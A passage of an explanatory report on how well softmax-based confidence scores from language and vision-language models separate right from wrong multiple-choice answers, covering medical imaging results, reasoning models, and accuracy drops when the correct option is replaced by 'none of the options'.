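| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.4 | 65.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0 | 64.2 | 39.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3 | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9 | 49.1 | 33.3 |

Confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well for GPT-4.1-Mini and Qwen2-VL-7B, although one model had three times the calibration error of the other. The probability of the answer letter was among the best of eight scores by AUROC for 11 of the 12 models, ahead of most methods that generate ten answers and measure how much they vary. But its best AUROC was only 72. For the most accurate model, the scores worked best on MRI scans, where the model was right 69% of the time, and poorly on tissue samples, where it was right 32% of the time. A hospital using these scores would therefore get less reliable warnings on the type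 of image where the model made more errors.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) gives a newer example of confidence scores that rank answers well but are poorly calibrated. Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 81.1 and an ECE of 33.1%. GPT-6 Luna was instead underconfident. If all its answers with confidence below 0.90 had been referred to a doctor, the doctor would have had to check 37 Spanish answers to catch three errors. At least one model in the study stated its probabilities in text, so these results do not purely test softmax outputs.

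### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives a letter, so the softmax measures confidence in the letter given those steps, not given the question alone. Suppose a model's reasoning ends at C in 60% of runs and at B in 40%, and the MSP for the final letter is 0.99 in every run. Over all runs, the chance of answering C is still only about 0.60. Estimating that chance requires running the model several times and counting the answers.

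Müller and colleagues found that this problem depends on the model. The gpt-oss models and Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning and then gave it nearly all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options, and their final probabilities remained more spread out. They were calibrated about as well as the base models or better. The researchers suspect differences in training but couldn't check because the companies had not published the training details.

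### When the right answer is not on the list

In the furniture example, "armchair" got a probability of 0.88 after "sofa" was removed from the list. Fazla and colleagues similarly replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct", which then became the right answer. Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, while average uncertainty rarely rose. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the ECE of the letter's probability increased from 39.8% to 51.8%.

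Among the questions that Qwen2.5-VL-72B first answered correctly, a lower probability on the original question somewhat predicted which answers would become wrong after the replacement, with an AUROC of 64.8. The AUROC was higher, at 79.8, when the researchers kept the correct option and only added "none" as a distractor.
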